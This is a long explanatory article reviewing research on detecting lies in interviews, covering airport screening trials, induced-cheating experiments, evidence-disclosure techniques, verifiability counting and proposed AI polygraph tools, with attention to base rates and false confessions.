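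The psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando designed an alternative called Controlled Cognitive Engagement, which tests the passenger's story and pays less attention to general signs of nerves. Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, a set of conference slides, divide the interview into three steps:

1. The agent starts a friendly conversation and notices how the passenger normally talks.
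2. The agent asks open questions that the passenger could not have predicted. The answers commit the passenger to a version of events.
3. The agent tests that version by asking about something the passenger ought to know if it is true, and watches for a change in behaviour.

After three rounds, the agent either clears the passenger or selects them for further checks. An agent could ask someone who claims to have studied at Oxford how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport. A real student can answer easily, but a liar who has memorised the name of a college may still have to invent a bus route, and the agent can follow up an evasive answer with another question. The agent doesn't need to know the route, because the method depends mostly on how the passenger's answers change under questioning. This differs from interviews in which the questioner already holds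 evidence.

*Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) reports a study of 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow. Agents using CCE asked about 10 questions, compared with 27 in the old interview, but passengers said about 203 words instead of 26 and revealed about 18 pieces of information instead of one. Both kinds of interview took around three minutes. Passengers enjoyed the CCE interview more and found it no less acceptable, although one objected to questions about personal history.

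### The airport trial

Ormerod and Dando compared the two methods in a randomised trial at several European airports. Bower reports in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* that the researchers assigned 79 of 162 security agents to a week of classroom teaching and a week of practice on the job, while the other 83 continued with the usual interview. All but two of the 79 passed the course.

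Over eight months, 204 mock passengers went through security with real tickets and luggage, telling false stories about their backgrounds. Each had a week to prepare and was paid £60, plus another £60 for getting through undetected. Only one mock passenger went through for every 1,000 genuine ones, so agents could not improve their scores much by suspecting everybody.

In their published study, Ormerod and Dando report that agents using the new interview caught 66% of the mock passengers, while agents watching for suspicious signs caught fewer than 5%. According to the University of Sussex's *Airport security study shows fraudsters more likely to be caught through conversation*, the gap widened between the first month and the sixth, as the new method's detection rate rose from 60% to 72% and the old method's fell from 6% to zero.

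The agents flagged less than 1% of genuine passengers with either method, so the high hit rate did not come from stopping many innocent people. The Council's idealised polygraph would have to fail about 8% of innocent people to catch 66% of liars, which makes the trial much more encouraging than anything in the polygraph literature.

"Less than 1%" is too vague a figure to calculate the precision from. With one mock passenger per 1,000 genuine ones, about 40% of the people flagged would be mock passengers if 0.1% of genuine passengers were flagged, but only 7% if 0.9% were. The researchers also didn't know whether the genuine passengers were telling the truth, so some of those flagged may really have been lying. And actual attackers are surely much rarer than the mock passengers were. If one in every million passengers were an attacker, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,500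 false alarms for each attacker caught. That might be tolerable if a flag led only to a bag search, but a flag would be a poor basis for an arrest.

The psychologist Mark Frank, whom Bower interviewed, objected that the mock passengers knew they faced no arrest or public shame. They may therefore have shown fewer signs of fear than a real attacker would, which would make the old method look worse than it is. It is impossible to check this from the audio recordings, because they do not capture the passengers' faces or movements.

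A more serious problem with applying the 66% to terrorists is that the mock passengers lied about their backgrounds, which is what the new interview tests. An attacker travelling under their own name, with a real job and reason for the trip, could answer most of the questions truthfully and lie only about what they meant to do. The method is probably better suited to finding smugglers with invented itineraries or people using someone else's identity.

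Some of the improvement could also have come from two weeks of fresh training, since the other agents received none. The rising detection rate makes a burst of enthusiasm a less likely explanation, but the comparison would have been fairer if the other agents had taken an equally long course in the old method. Ormerod and Dando sell their method through a company, so a replication by people with no stake in it would be especially valuable. Krüger, Feijoo-Fernández and Ghelfi, researchers who work with the German, Spanish and Swiss police, have since proposed a common standard for such studies in *Well done! Or how to Avoid Dangers of Pseudoscience* (2025).

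### Adding AI to the polygraph

In their slides, Ormerod and Dando doubted that machines could take over this work, because no sign of deception is reliable by itself and someone has to challenge the liar's story. American security officials have still hoped that software will find signals that human examiners miss. A guest in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026) called the polygraph the only real tool the United States has for catching spies, and expected AI to produce a better one.

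Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reported that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate whether people were trustworthy by analysing text, voices and faces. Sternstein drew on declassified slides and earlier official statements. The work comes under the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people who hold or apply for security clearances.

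On September 30, after Sternstein asked about criticisms of the plans, the agency replied that its "Modernizing Polygraph" research did not include generative AI, large language models, or voice or facial expression analysis. It said it would keep watching those technologies in case they became useful. The agency did not address the other AI models in the slides, which look for patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language, so it is unclear how much of the original plan it has dropped.

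The lawyers, scientists and AI auditors whom Sternstein consulted warned that such analysis lacks scientific backing, could violate civil liberties and would compound errors. One way errors could compound is through the examples used to train the software. Developers rarely know for certain who lied in real screening interviews, and if they use the examiners' verdicts instead, the software will reproduce the examiners' mistakes. An agency might then treat the software's agreement with an examiner as independent confirmation.

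Errors can also compound when an agency combines several tests. Suppose it adds a voice test and a face test to the polygraph, and each of the three tests catches 80% of spies and fails 16% of innocent people, the same rates as the sensitive threshold in the Council's table. If the tests err independently and the agency suspects anyone who fails at least one, it will suspect about 4,070 of the 9,990 innocent employees.

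Combining three tests can help if the agency acts only when someone fails all of them. If the tests' errors are independent, about 5 of the 10 spies and 41 innocent people would fail all three. Under the strict polygraph threshold, about as many innocent people failed, but only two spies were caught. The Council saw good theoretical reasons to expect such an improvement but found no serious studies of these combinations.

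Requiring three failures protects fewer innocent people if the tests tend to fail the same ones. Pulse, voice and facial expression can all change when someone is frightened, so an anxious but loyal employee might well fail all three tests. In the worst case, where all three always give the same result, requiring three failures would be no better than using one test, and 1,598 innocent people would still fail. An agency could check for this overlap before testing its staff by giving all three tests to people it knows are telling the truth and counting how many fail more than one.

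## Interviewing people who may have cheated in a trivia game

Researchers paid the mock passengers at the airports to lie, and in most laboratory experiments a researcher tells the speakers to lie. Timothy Levine's laboratory at Michigan State University found a way to record lies that people chose to tell. The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) explains the procedure.

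A student arrives for what looks like a study of teamwork and plays a ten-question trivia game with a partner who secretly works for the researchers. Each player has a stack of banknotes, and the experimenter takes some away whenever the pair misses a question. The pair misses most questions, because few students know, for example, who discovered X-rays. Partway through, the experimenter gets a phone call about an emergency and leaves the room, leaving the answers in a folder within easy reach. The partner suggests cheating but drops the idea if the student doesn't want to. Several minutes later, the experimenter returns and the game resumes. Afterwards, an interviewer questions the two players separately, on video, and usually asks whether anyone cheated.

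The partner knows whether the student cheated, so the researchers have ground truth without having told anyone to lie. The students also have something to lose because, as Levine points out in *NSF Truth and Lie Video Collection*, money is at stake, universities punish cheating, and the cheating took place in federally funded research. Honest students want to be believed too, so the interviews are adversarial in much the same way as police interviews.

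Unlike in the standard experiment, the students decide for themselves whether to cheat, so the cheaters may differ from the others in ways that have nothing to do with lying, such as being bolder, and judges may react to those differences. This drawback seems acceptable because real investigators face the same complication and the lies are more natural.

About a third of the cheaters confess, depending on the questions, and the rest lie. By 2009 the laboratory had almost 300 tapes, which it has used in many experiments. In one experiment, some people watched *Lie to Me*, a television drama about a psychologist who solves crimes by reading body language, before judging the tapes. They caught no more liars than people who had not watched it, and they wrongly accused more honest students.

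### What the judge knows beforehand

In 2010 J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw published a series of experiments on what they called "content in context". Judges who only saw people being interviewed were right 57% of the time on average, compared with 75% for judges who were also told background facts about the situation the interviewees were describing, as Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021) report in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*.

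Background facts help because a judge can compare them with what the speaker says. Suppose a student explains a high score by saying that the questions were easy. A judge who knows that most pairs miss most of the questions has reason to doubt this, but a stranger doesn't. If judges made errors equally often on lies and truths, an increase in accuracy from 57% to 75% would raise the likelihood ratio of an accusation from about 1.3 to 3.

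In all but one of the studies, only the background information varied, so the judges who did better had no better view of the speakers' behaviour. John E. Reid and Associates' *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010) quotes this point. The company teaches police the Reid Technique, a widely used interrogation method, and took the study as support for its advice to read clusters of behaviour alongside the facts of the case. The study supports using the facts of the case but gives no reason to think that reading the behaviour adds anything. In the 2013 experiment on speakers' incentives, watching the speaker made well-informed judges less accurate.

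Levine advises interviewers to ignore behaviour. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) distinguishes cues, which a listener can count, from content, which a listener has to understand. The number of details in a story is a cue, while content includes whether those details make sense given everything else the listener knows. Levine has no visual memory, so he cannot honestly give a visually detailed description of something he has witnessed. An interviewer who counted visual details would be inclined to disbelieve him unless they knew about his memory.

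Judges can also use background knowledge they already have. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) mentions a 2001 study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews were about issues on their own campus.

### Which questions help

Levine's laboratory also varied the interviewer's questions. In one version, the interviewer asked about cheating and then asked, "Why should I believe you?" Judges who watched these interviews were right half the time or less. In another version, the interviewer asked what the partner would say when interviewed, and judges were right 70% of the time. Levine's explanation is that the first question surprises honest people, who often struggle to answer it. They can easily answer the second because they know what happened and expect their partner to describe the same thing, while a cheater has to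 guess whether the partner will keep quiet.

Levine, Blair and Clare (2014), in *Diagnostic Utility*, developed this idea in six experiments. In the last, judges watched interviews that used one of three sets of questions. Buckley and Fränz (2016), in *Deception Detection*, repeated it with the same tapes and 52 military officers from 23 countries who were studying at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The table shows how often each group of judges was right:

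| Questions | Experienced judges, 2014 | Students, 2014 | Officers, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about the game, then "Did cheating occur?" and "Why should I believe you?" | 29% | 39% | 36% |
| Also experience with trivia games, and what the partner would say | 64% | 67% | 55% |
| A detailed account of the game, how the student knew each right answer, and what the partner will say | 72% | 73% | 70% |

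All the students on these tapes denied cheating, and half of them were lying. Judges who believed everybody would therefore have scored 50%, and no confessions contributed to the score of about 70% in the bottom row. Experience made little difference, and officers with formal interview training did slightly worse on all three sets than officers without it, although that gap could easily be due to chance.

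But the tapes showed only twelve people, two liars and two honest students for each set of questions, so a few unusually believable or awkward speakers could account for some of the difference between the sets. The officers' results can't rule this out, because they watched the same twelve people.

In *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, Levine (2018) makes a similar complaint about research on cues. In a typical study, the best combination of cues separates truths from lies with about 68% accuracy, but the next study, with different speakers, finds that other cues work or that the same cue indicates the opposite. He recommends testing every such finding on new material. His question sets need the same testing and have had some, since the first three experiments in *Diagnostic Utility* also produced accuracy above 70%. The general claim that questions matter is therefore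 better supported than the exact figures in the table.

Some differences between questions matter much less. In a 2013 study, Levine, Shulman and colleagues gave 104 people the chance to cheat and then interviewed them in one of four styles: accusatory, non-accusatory, with "bait" questions, or with claims to have evidence that did not exist. When 157 others watched the tapes, the style made no reliable difference to how accurately they detected lies. An aggressive tone may do little to separate liars from honest people unless the questions are harder for liars to answer.

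The judges in that study were right 72% of the time overall, and 70% when the researchers left out the confessions. Adjusting for the base rate as well lowered the figure to 62%. Most of the drop therefore came from correcting for the mix of honest and lying students, which had favoured judges with a truth bias.

As an invented example, suppose three quarters of the students who did not confess were honest, and judges cleared 78% of the honest students and caught 46% of the liars. The judges would be right 70% of the time overall, with a balanced accuracy of 62%. They would catch about the same share of lies as Bond and DePaulo's judges, who caught 47%, but would falsely accuse a much smaller share of honest people (22% instead of 39%). That would be an improvement, but they would still miss most of the liars.

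### Interviews by experts

In all these experiments the judges watched interviews conducted by someone else, usually with a fixed list of questions. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), experts could ask whatever they liked. According to ScienceBlog's *Experts nearly perfect in determining truth in interrogations using active question methods*, in the few earlier studies where experts questioned suspects, either the questions were scripted or the experts could not seek a confession.

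*Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes how the first expert, a Reid-trained interrogator who taught police and soldiers, interviewed 33 students for about four minutes each. The expert asked how they had known the answers they got right and how someone would go about cheating. The expert also told them that their partner would be interviewed next and asked what the partner would say. Finally, the expert threatened an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for the money would not be so bad.

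Four of the 33 had cheated. All four confessed, nobody confessed falsely, and the expert judged all 33 correctly.

In the second experiment, five federal agents conducted 89 interviews, each in their own style, some lasting three minutes and others more than 15. The student or the partner had cheated in 40 of the 89 games. In 87 interviews (97.8%), the agents were right about whether anyone had cheated, and in 95.5% they were right about who had. They got confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating, and again there were no false confessions.

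Other students then watched the recordings. Those who saw the first expert's interviews were right 79.1% of the time, and those who saw 36 randomly chosen interviews by the agents were right 93.6% of the time. Levine and his colleagues concluded that a good interviewer brings out answers that anyone can interpret.

### How much is detection and how much is confession?

A judge who believed everything the students said, including confessions, would have scored 33 out of 33 in the first experiment, because every cheater confessed and every denial was true. ScienceBlog puts the odds against the expert's perfect score at 100 million to one, but that compares the expert with someone tossing a coin. Even without the confessions, a judge who called all 33 students honest would have been right about 29 of them, or 88%.

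In the second experiment, a judge who believed every confession and every denial would have been right about the 34 confessions and the 49 honest students, and wrong about the six cheating cases in which nobody confessed. That is 83 out of 89, or 93.3%. The students who watched the tapes scored 93.6%, which is therefore very weak evidence that they could tell which denials were lies.

The agents did a little better than this, making only two mistakes about whether students had cheated. Assuming they believed the confessions, they must have recognised at least four of the six cases in which a student cheated and didn't confess, and wrongly suspected at most two of the 49 honest students. This suggests very good detection, though it is based on only six unconfessed cases. Most of the agents' success came from getting people to confess.

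Levine would not see this as an objection. *Active Deception Detection* (Levine, 2014) lists three parts of active detection: gathering information to check what people say, asking questions that prompt signs of lying, and encouraging honest admissions. An investigator wants to know what happened, and a true confession answers that better than a correct hunch. This seems right for police work. An experiment that forbids interviewers to seek confessions leaves out one of their main tools.

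But this means the experts' scores are weak evidence of how well they judge speakers who will not confess. Students who had cheated at a quiz for a few dollars, and had just heard that this would not be so bad, had little to lose by admitting it. In some of the games the partner was the one who cheated, and the students had even less to lose by reporting that. Someone facing prison would presumably refuse to confess more often, and the interviewer would again have to judge denials. The best evidence on denials from the trivia game is the 62% in the 2013 study and the 70% or so from the most effective questions.

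Levine and his colleagues accept part of this. In a passage Jarrett quotes, they write that high accuracy depends on asking the right questions in the right way, getting informative answers, and having a realistic chance that encouraging people to be honest will work.

### Liars with a prepared story

The cheaters had little time to prepare, because the opportunity to cheat was unexpected and they had to explain themselves after the game. They had no alibi and knew their partner only from the game. Asking "What will your partner say?" should work best in this situation. Two accomplices who had spent a week agreeing on a story could both answer easily, and the question wouldn't apply to someone who cheated alone.

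The airport trial is somewhat reassuring because agents using the new interview caught 66% of the mock passengers, even though the passengers had a week to prepare. However, those passengers had invented whole backgrounds, which gave the agents far more to test than a prepared story about one short event would.

Levine recommends that interviewers investigate before they interview. They can then ask questions whose answers they can check, and they will understand the replies better. They can also hold back what they know until the suspect has committed to a story. Preparing a story helps a liar much less if the interviewer knows facts it has to fit. But the method depends on evidence that a detective with only a vague suspicion doesn't have. In the trivia game, the interviewers knew where and when any cheating had taken place, who was in the room and how hard the questions were.

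The US government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (HIG) draws on induced-cheating experiments like this one in its review of interrogation research, and notes that most of the findings it discusses come from laboratories. More field research would help show how far the results apply outside the laboratory.

### False evidence and false confessions

In the 2013 study, 80% of cheaters confessed when interviewers falsely claimed to have evidence, compared with 20% when interviewers asked non-accusatory questions. Observers did not judge any one style of interview reliably better than the others, so the benefit of the false claim was that more cheaters confessed.

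Innocent people may also confess. *The Cutting Edge of Confession Evidence*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that accusatory tactics unnecessarily increase the risk of false confessions, and traces their main versions to John E. Reid's interrogation manual. Someone who believes the police have proof may decide that denial is hopeless, particularly if the interviewer has also suggested that the offence was understandable.

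No innocent person confessed in the 2013 study or in either of the 2014 experiments, but the two 2014 experiments included only 78 honest students. Even if nearly 4% of innocent people confessed under such questioning, a group of 78 would have about a 5% chance of producing no false confessions. These students also clearly remembered what they had done a short time before, and most were questioned for only a few minutes. They were in a much better position than a tired suspect who has been interrogated for hours about a night they barely remember.

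Even a low rate of false confessions would matter a great deal if few suspects were guilty. Suppose interrogators question 1,000 people, 50 of them guilty, and obtain confessions from 80% of the guilty and 4% of the innocent. They would get 40 true confessions and 38 false ones. The 4% is roughly the highest rate consistent with the 2014 results, not an estimate of the true rate. Still, a small study that found no false confessions does not show that it is safe to use false evidence on large numbers of suspects. Investigators can reduce the danger by checking whether a confession contains facts only the culprit would know.

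### How people discover lies in everyday life

Levine's interest in evidence and confessions goes back to a survey that he, Hee Sun Park and three colleagues published in 2002. They asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and describe how they found out. Buckley and Fränz reprint the results for 194 lies:

| How the person discovered the lie | Number of lies | Share |
|---|---|---|
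| Information from someone else | 62 | 32% |
| A combination of methods | 60 | 31% |
| Physical evidence | 35 | 18% |
| A confession, including accidental ones | 27 | 14% |
| The liar's words or behaviour at the time | 4 | 2% |
| A conflict with something the person already knew | 4 | 2% |
| Other | 2 | 1% |

Most of the liars were people the students knew, such as friends, partners or relatives, and the students usually learned the truth hours, weeks or months later. Only seven of the 27 confessions came after the student asked for one. Outside the laboratory, people seem to learn of lies from third parties much more often than by questioning the liar.

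Later surveys have mostly found the same pattern. Across four of them, 82% of the clues people mentioned came from outside the liar's behaviour, according to Sánchez and colleagues. The military officers relied on behaviour more, citing it for 5 of 29 lies, but the sample is small and many officers did not complete this part of the study.

These surveys can't measure how many lies each method catches. They include only lies that people discovered, and it is hard to be sure of a lie without evidence or a confession. If someone correctly suspected a friend because of a nervous laugh but never confirmed it, that lie would probably not appear, and neither would the honest friends whom people wrongly suspected.

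Asking how a person finally discovered a lie also misses whatever made them start looking. To study this, Sánchez and colleagues had people fill in an online questionnaire every time they thought they had detected a lie over a ten-week period. Many of the lies came to light when the person had not suspected anything, often through outside information. When people did become suspicious, they watched the speaker's behaviour and looked for other information, but found the other information more useful. Behaviour may therefore help arouse suspicion, even though it rarely settles whether someone lied.

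## Interviews built on evidence that can be checked

People discover most lies through outside information, so interviewers should do better if they plan interviews around it. How much this helps depends on what the lie is about. Suppose a man who stole money from a shop tells the police that he never went in, that he was on the 9:15 train at the time, and that he has no plans to steal again. The police have his fingerprints from the shop, which contradict his claim that he never went in. Ticket records that nobody has checked yet could expose the lie about the train. No record can show directly whether he plans to steal again.

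Psychologists have designed interviews for each of these situations and have had the most success when the interviewer already holds evidence. Knowing about the case is not enough by itself. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005), 30 police investigators with an average of almost 22 years' service questioned students who might have taken part in a mock drug deal. The officers read a case file beforehand and could ask whatever they liked. They were right 57% of the time, the same rate as when they watched a colleague's interview on video.

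### Holding back the evidence

Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and their colleagues developed a technique called the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer first asks for an account in the interviewee's own words, without mentioning the evidence. The interviewer then asks questions that rule out innocent explanations for the evidence before revealing it.

In Hartwig's mock theft, guilty students took money from a briefcase in a shop. Innocent students went to the same shop and did a task that required them to touch the briefcase. Both groups left fingerprints on it, so the fingerprints alone cannot show who took the money. An interview could go like this:

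| Stage | Guilty student | Innocent student |
|---|---|---|
| The interviewer asks what the student did that day | Leaves out the shop | Mentions going to the shop |
| The interviewer asks whether the student went into any shops, saw a briefcase or touched one | Admits going into the shop but denies seeing a briefcase | Says they moved a briefcase to reach something |
| The interviewer reveals the fingerprints | Has to keep denying it or change the story | Has nothing to change |

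The interviewer asks the questions in the middle to rule out excuses. If the interviewer went straight from the free account to the fingerprints, the thief could say he had forgotten to mention moving the briefcase, and an honest person might well say the same. Once the thief has denied seeing a briefcase, that excuse contradicts his answer.

If the interviewer reveals the fingerprints at the start, the thief can say that he moved the briefcase, which is what an innocent student would say. Yet American police usually begin by revealing their evidence, according to a 1996 study of 182 interrogations that Hartwig describes.

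As an invented example, suppose that 60% of guilty students deny touching the briefcase when they don't know about the fingerprints, and that 10% of innocent students also deny it because they are frightened or have forgotten. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprints first, perhaps 5% of each group will still deny it. The ratio falls to 1, so a denial no longer helps to separate the two groups.

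This works only if innocent people talk freely. When Hartwig asked 82 mock suspects about their plans, 61% of the liars had prepared a strategy, compared with 38% of the truth-tellers, whose most common strategy was to describe what had happened. About 83% of the truth-tellers expected the interviewer to believe them. Hartwig attributes this confidence to a belief that innocence is visible, but untrained interviewers believed only 57% of the truth-tellers.

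An interviewer can also reveal a single piece of evidence in stages. *Using large language model based AI suspects* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026) explains a tool for this, the Evidence Framing Matrix, which varies how strong a source the interviewer cites and how specific the claim is. With the briefcase, an interviewer might first mention "information" that the suspect was near the shop, then say the information places the suspect inside it, and finally reveal the fingerprints on the briefcase. A liar who denies everything contradicts the evidence several times, while one who admits a little more at each stage contradicts their own earlier answers each time.

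### How well the technique works

Hartwig and her colleagues first tested the timing alone. They interviewed 64 students about the theft, revealing the evidence either at the start or at the end, and showed the recordings to 128 other students. These observers were right 42% of the time when the evidence was revealed early and 61% when it was revealed late, which is still not much better than guessing. With late disclosure, they caught 68% of the liars and wrongly accused 46% of the truth-tellers, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

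The technique did much better in an experiment that the same researchers published in 2006, in which 82 police trainees each interviewed one mock suspect. Half had received about three hours of training in how to find the incriminating facts in a case file and plan questions around them. If a witness had seen the suspect's car near the scene, for example, the trained group would ask whether the suspect owned a car, what it looked like and where the suspect had driven it that day. The training did not cover body language or other cues to lying. The untrained group read the same kind of file and interviewed as they pleased.

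Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment in China with members of the public as interviewers. The suspects, also volunteers, played someone who had left a backpack at a railway station, and half of them lied to hide a bomb. One group of interviewers had no training, a second spent about 20 minutes on written and video instructions, and a third also practised on two suspects played by a language model and received feedback. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the two studies.

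| Interviewers | Liars caught | Truth-tellers cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, untrained | 11 of 20 | 12 of 21 | 56% |
| 2006, trained | 18 of 21 | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 2026, untrained | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 46% |
| 2026, instructions | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 62% |
| 2026, instructions and practice | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 88% |

In a 2006 study, training made interviewers 5.7 times as likely to accuse a guilty suspect as an innocent one, up from about 1.3 times. Half the suspects were guilty, and 86% of the trained interviewers' accusations were correct. If 20 customers had touched the briefcase and only one was a thief, an accusation made at the same rates would have about a 23% chance of being right.

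The 85% figure is the technique's best-known result, and *Scientific Interrogation*, a 2025 overview, still cites it. It comes from 41 interviews, and the 15% false-alarm rate depends on just three innocent suspects, so the study needed to be repeated.

Li's experiment supports it only in part. Training barely changed how many liars the interviewers caught. Almost all the improvement came from accusing fewer honest people, whom untrained interviewers accused 10 times out of 13. This is surprising because both of the computerised suspects used for practice were liars. Perhaps seeing how a liar contradicts the evidence helped interviewers notice when a real suspect didn't. Liars contradicted the evidence about 4.5 times on average in both trained groups, compared with 1.5 times with untrained interviewers, so practice seems to have improved people's judgement more than their questioning. But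 the difference in accuracy between the two trained groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and Li and colleagues call the advantage of practice "not particularly robust".

Many more studies have counted contradictions without asking anyone for a verdict. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies of consistency with about 4,370 participants. It reports differences as g, the gap between the averages for liars and truth-tellers divided by the typical spread within each group. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, give a formula for turning g into accuracy when half the statements are lies:

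accuracy = Φ(g/2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The formula assumes that liars' and truth-tellers' scores form two bell curves of equal width, and that the judge puts the threshold halfway between them. Applied to the four kinds of consistency, it gives:

| Consistency between | g | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and the evidence | 1.38 | 75% |
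| The statements of several people who tell the same story | 0.39 | 58% |
| The parts of one statement | 0.22 | 54% |
| One person's statements on different occasions | 0.05 | 51% |

Only consistency with the evidence separates liars from truth-tellers well. The difference found in how closely several people's accounts match could be due to chance, and someone who repeats the same story a week later is no more likely to be honest than someone who changes it. Liars often try to stick to their story, and honest people can misremember.

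*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than when they revealed it early. It also found signs that small studies were inflating some of the effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The true difference may therefore be smaller, and 75% is probably a better guide than 85% to what a trained interviewer could achieve.

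These results apply when the suspect talks and the interviewer has sound evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. Li and colleagues did not let their suspects stay silent or answer "no comment", because no interview technique works on someone who won't talk. A real suspect may guess what evidence the police have or learn it from a lawyer. The evidence in the experiments was always true, but a real witness may have mistaken somebody else for the suspect. An honest suspect will then contradict the evidence, and an interviewer who trusts the witness will take this as a sign of guilt.

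Forgetfulness can have the same effect. Li and colleagues counted "I can't remember exactly" as a contradiction, which was reasonable in an experiment where they knew who was lying. They cite other researchers' warning that treating omissions and vague denials as contradictions could strengthen an interviewer's presumption of guilt. A suspect who leaves out a trip to the shop may have thought it too dull to mention, so flatly denying the trip when asked directly should count for much more than leaving it out of the free account.

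### Counting details that someone could check

Interviewers often have no evidence yet about a statement. The psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed the verifiability approach for judging such statements by how much checkable detail they contain. Liars want to give plenty of detail because it sounds convincing, but they also fear that an investigator will check it, so they may give details that nobody can check.

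Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, count a detail as verifiable if it describes something the speaker did with a named or identifiable person, something such a person witnessed, something a security camera may have recorded, or something that left a record, such as a card payment or a phone call. Someone who says "I bought a coffee by card at the station and drank it with my colleague Anna Berg" has given two verifiable details. "I wandered round the park, watched some dogs and got cold" is about as detailed, but none of its details are verifiable.

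The person counting details does not check them, so a liar who invents a coffee with Anna Berg gets the same credit as someone who really had one. The method therefore depends on liars fearing a check. The interviewer can encourage that fear by telling speakers beforehand that someone may check their details, an instruction researchers call the information protocol.

If the warning works, honest people will give more checkable details, while liars will give about as many as before. Honest people often leave out receipts and names because they see no reason to mention them, and can easily add them once they know they matter. Liars have few real details to add, and each one they invent is a risk.

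*The verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that truth-tellers gave more verifiable details than liars (g = 0.42, from 20 comparisons with 1,532 people) and that verifiable details made up a larger share of what they said (g = 0.49). The number of unverifiable details did not reliably distinguish the groups. The gap in the number of verifiable details depended on whether speakers had received the warning, which fits the theory. But comparisons between studies are weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns the warning, because the studies may differ in other ways too.

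*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered direct replication of the part of a 2014 experiment by Nahari, Vrij and Fisher in which speakers received the warning. Preregistration makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. This kind of replication can test whether warned liars give fewer checkable details than warned truth-tellers, but not whether the warning widens the gap, which would require an unwarned group.

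A second meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), found a gap of 0.49 in the number of verifiable details (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). Loconte and colleagues convert this gap into an accuracy of 59.7%, and the same formula converts the interval into a range of about 55% to 64%. At 59.7% accuracy, the likelihood ratio of an accusation is about 1.5, compared with 1.2 for the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's data.

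The accuracy is low because people in the same group vary so much. One set of 64 handwritten alibis came from students who had either stolen an exam in a mock crime or just walked around campus. Honest students gave an average of 8.3 verifiable details and liars 3.5, but the standard deviation among the honest students was 8.7, larger than their average. Many of them must have given very few verifiable details. An honest person who spent the evening alone at home would also have few to give.

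The gap also varies with the situation. In the second meta-analysis, it was much larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi, which is encouraging for police work. But it was smaller when speakers had an incentive to appear credible, and real suspects have a very strong one. The researchers called for larger samples and independent replications.

Liars who know about the method can easily counter it by placing a lie among true details that can be checked. A thief can have coffee with a colleague, steal the money and then go to a lecture, and afterwards describe the coffee and the lecture in full. Only the account of the few minutes in between would be false. Loconte and colleagues observe that real lies are often embedded in true accounts like this, whereas most research on automated lie detection uses made-up accounts.

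An investigator can defeat some of these tricks by checking the details. If the card payment happened at 2:10 and the theft at 2:30, the coffee is no alibi. If Anna Berg says she was in another city, the investigator now has evidence against her statement and can hold it back for the next interview. Accounts with few checkable details look most suspicious by this count, but they are also the hardest to check. A low count is therefore a reason to ask the speaker for something checkable, not to accuse them.

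### Judging only how detailed an account is

Counting verifiable details takes trained coders. In 2023 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues proposed a shortcut that anyone can use, which is to rate only how detailed a statement is and treat detailed accounts as true and sparse ones as false. Kleinberg and colleagues report that people who followed this rule were right 65–70% of the time, compared with 50–52% for people who judged truthfulness directly.

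In one of the experiments behind the proposal, 230 people each rated 16 of the campus alibis. Those who rated how truthful the alibis were gave true and false ones almost the same scores. Those who rated only how detailed they were, or only how checkable, gave the true ones clearly higher scores. In a later experiment, telling people that their detail ratings would be used to catch liars made no clear difference to how well the ratings distinguished truth from lies.

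A single cue is easier to apply consistently than many, which may explain why people do better when they ignore other information. An untrained judge may notice a plausible detail in one statement and a strange phrase in the next, and weigh them differently each time. Loconte and colleagues put the accuracy of content analyses that combine many verbal cues at about 70%, but those analyses use trained coders who apply the same criteria to every statement.

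People also disagree about how the amount of detail relates to lying. Of the 246 people Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) surveyed in *I Told You So!*, about 35% thought liars give less detail, 37% thought they give more, and 27% thought it makes no difference. People who knew more about which verbal cues work rated true statements as slightly more credible (r = .14), but were no better at recognising false ones. Knowing the right cues therefore seems to help much less than being told to use only one of them.

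Accuracy of 65–70% may be hard to reach with other statements. One of the experiments used interview transcripts in which honest speakers gave an average of 38 details and liars 26, a gap of 0.96 standard deviations. By the formula above, even someone who counted the details perfectly would reach only about 68% with those transcripts. The gap is usually smaller. *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) puts it at 0.28 to 0.45, which would limit the rule to about 56–59%. The rule also needs a threshold, and one that is reasonable for an account of a 15-minute walk would be far too low for an account of a week's holiday.

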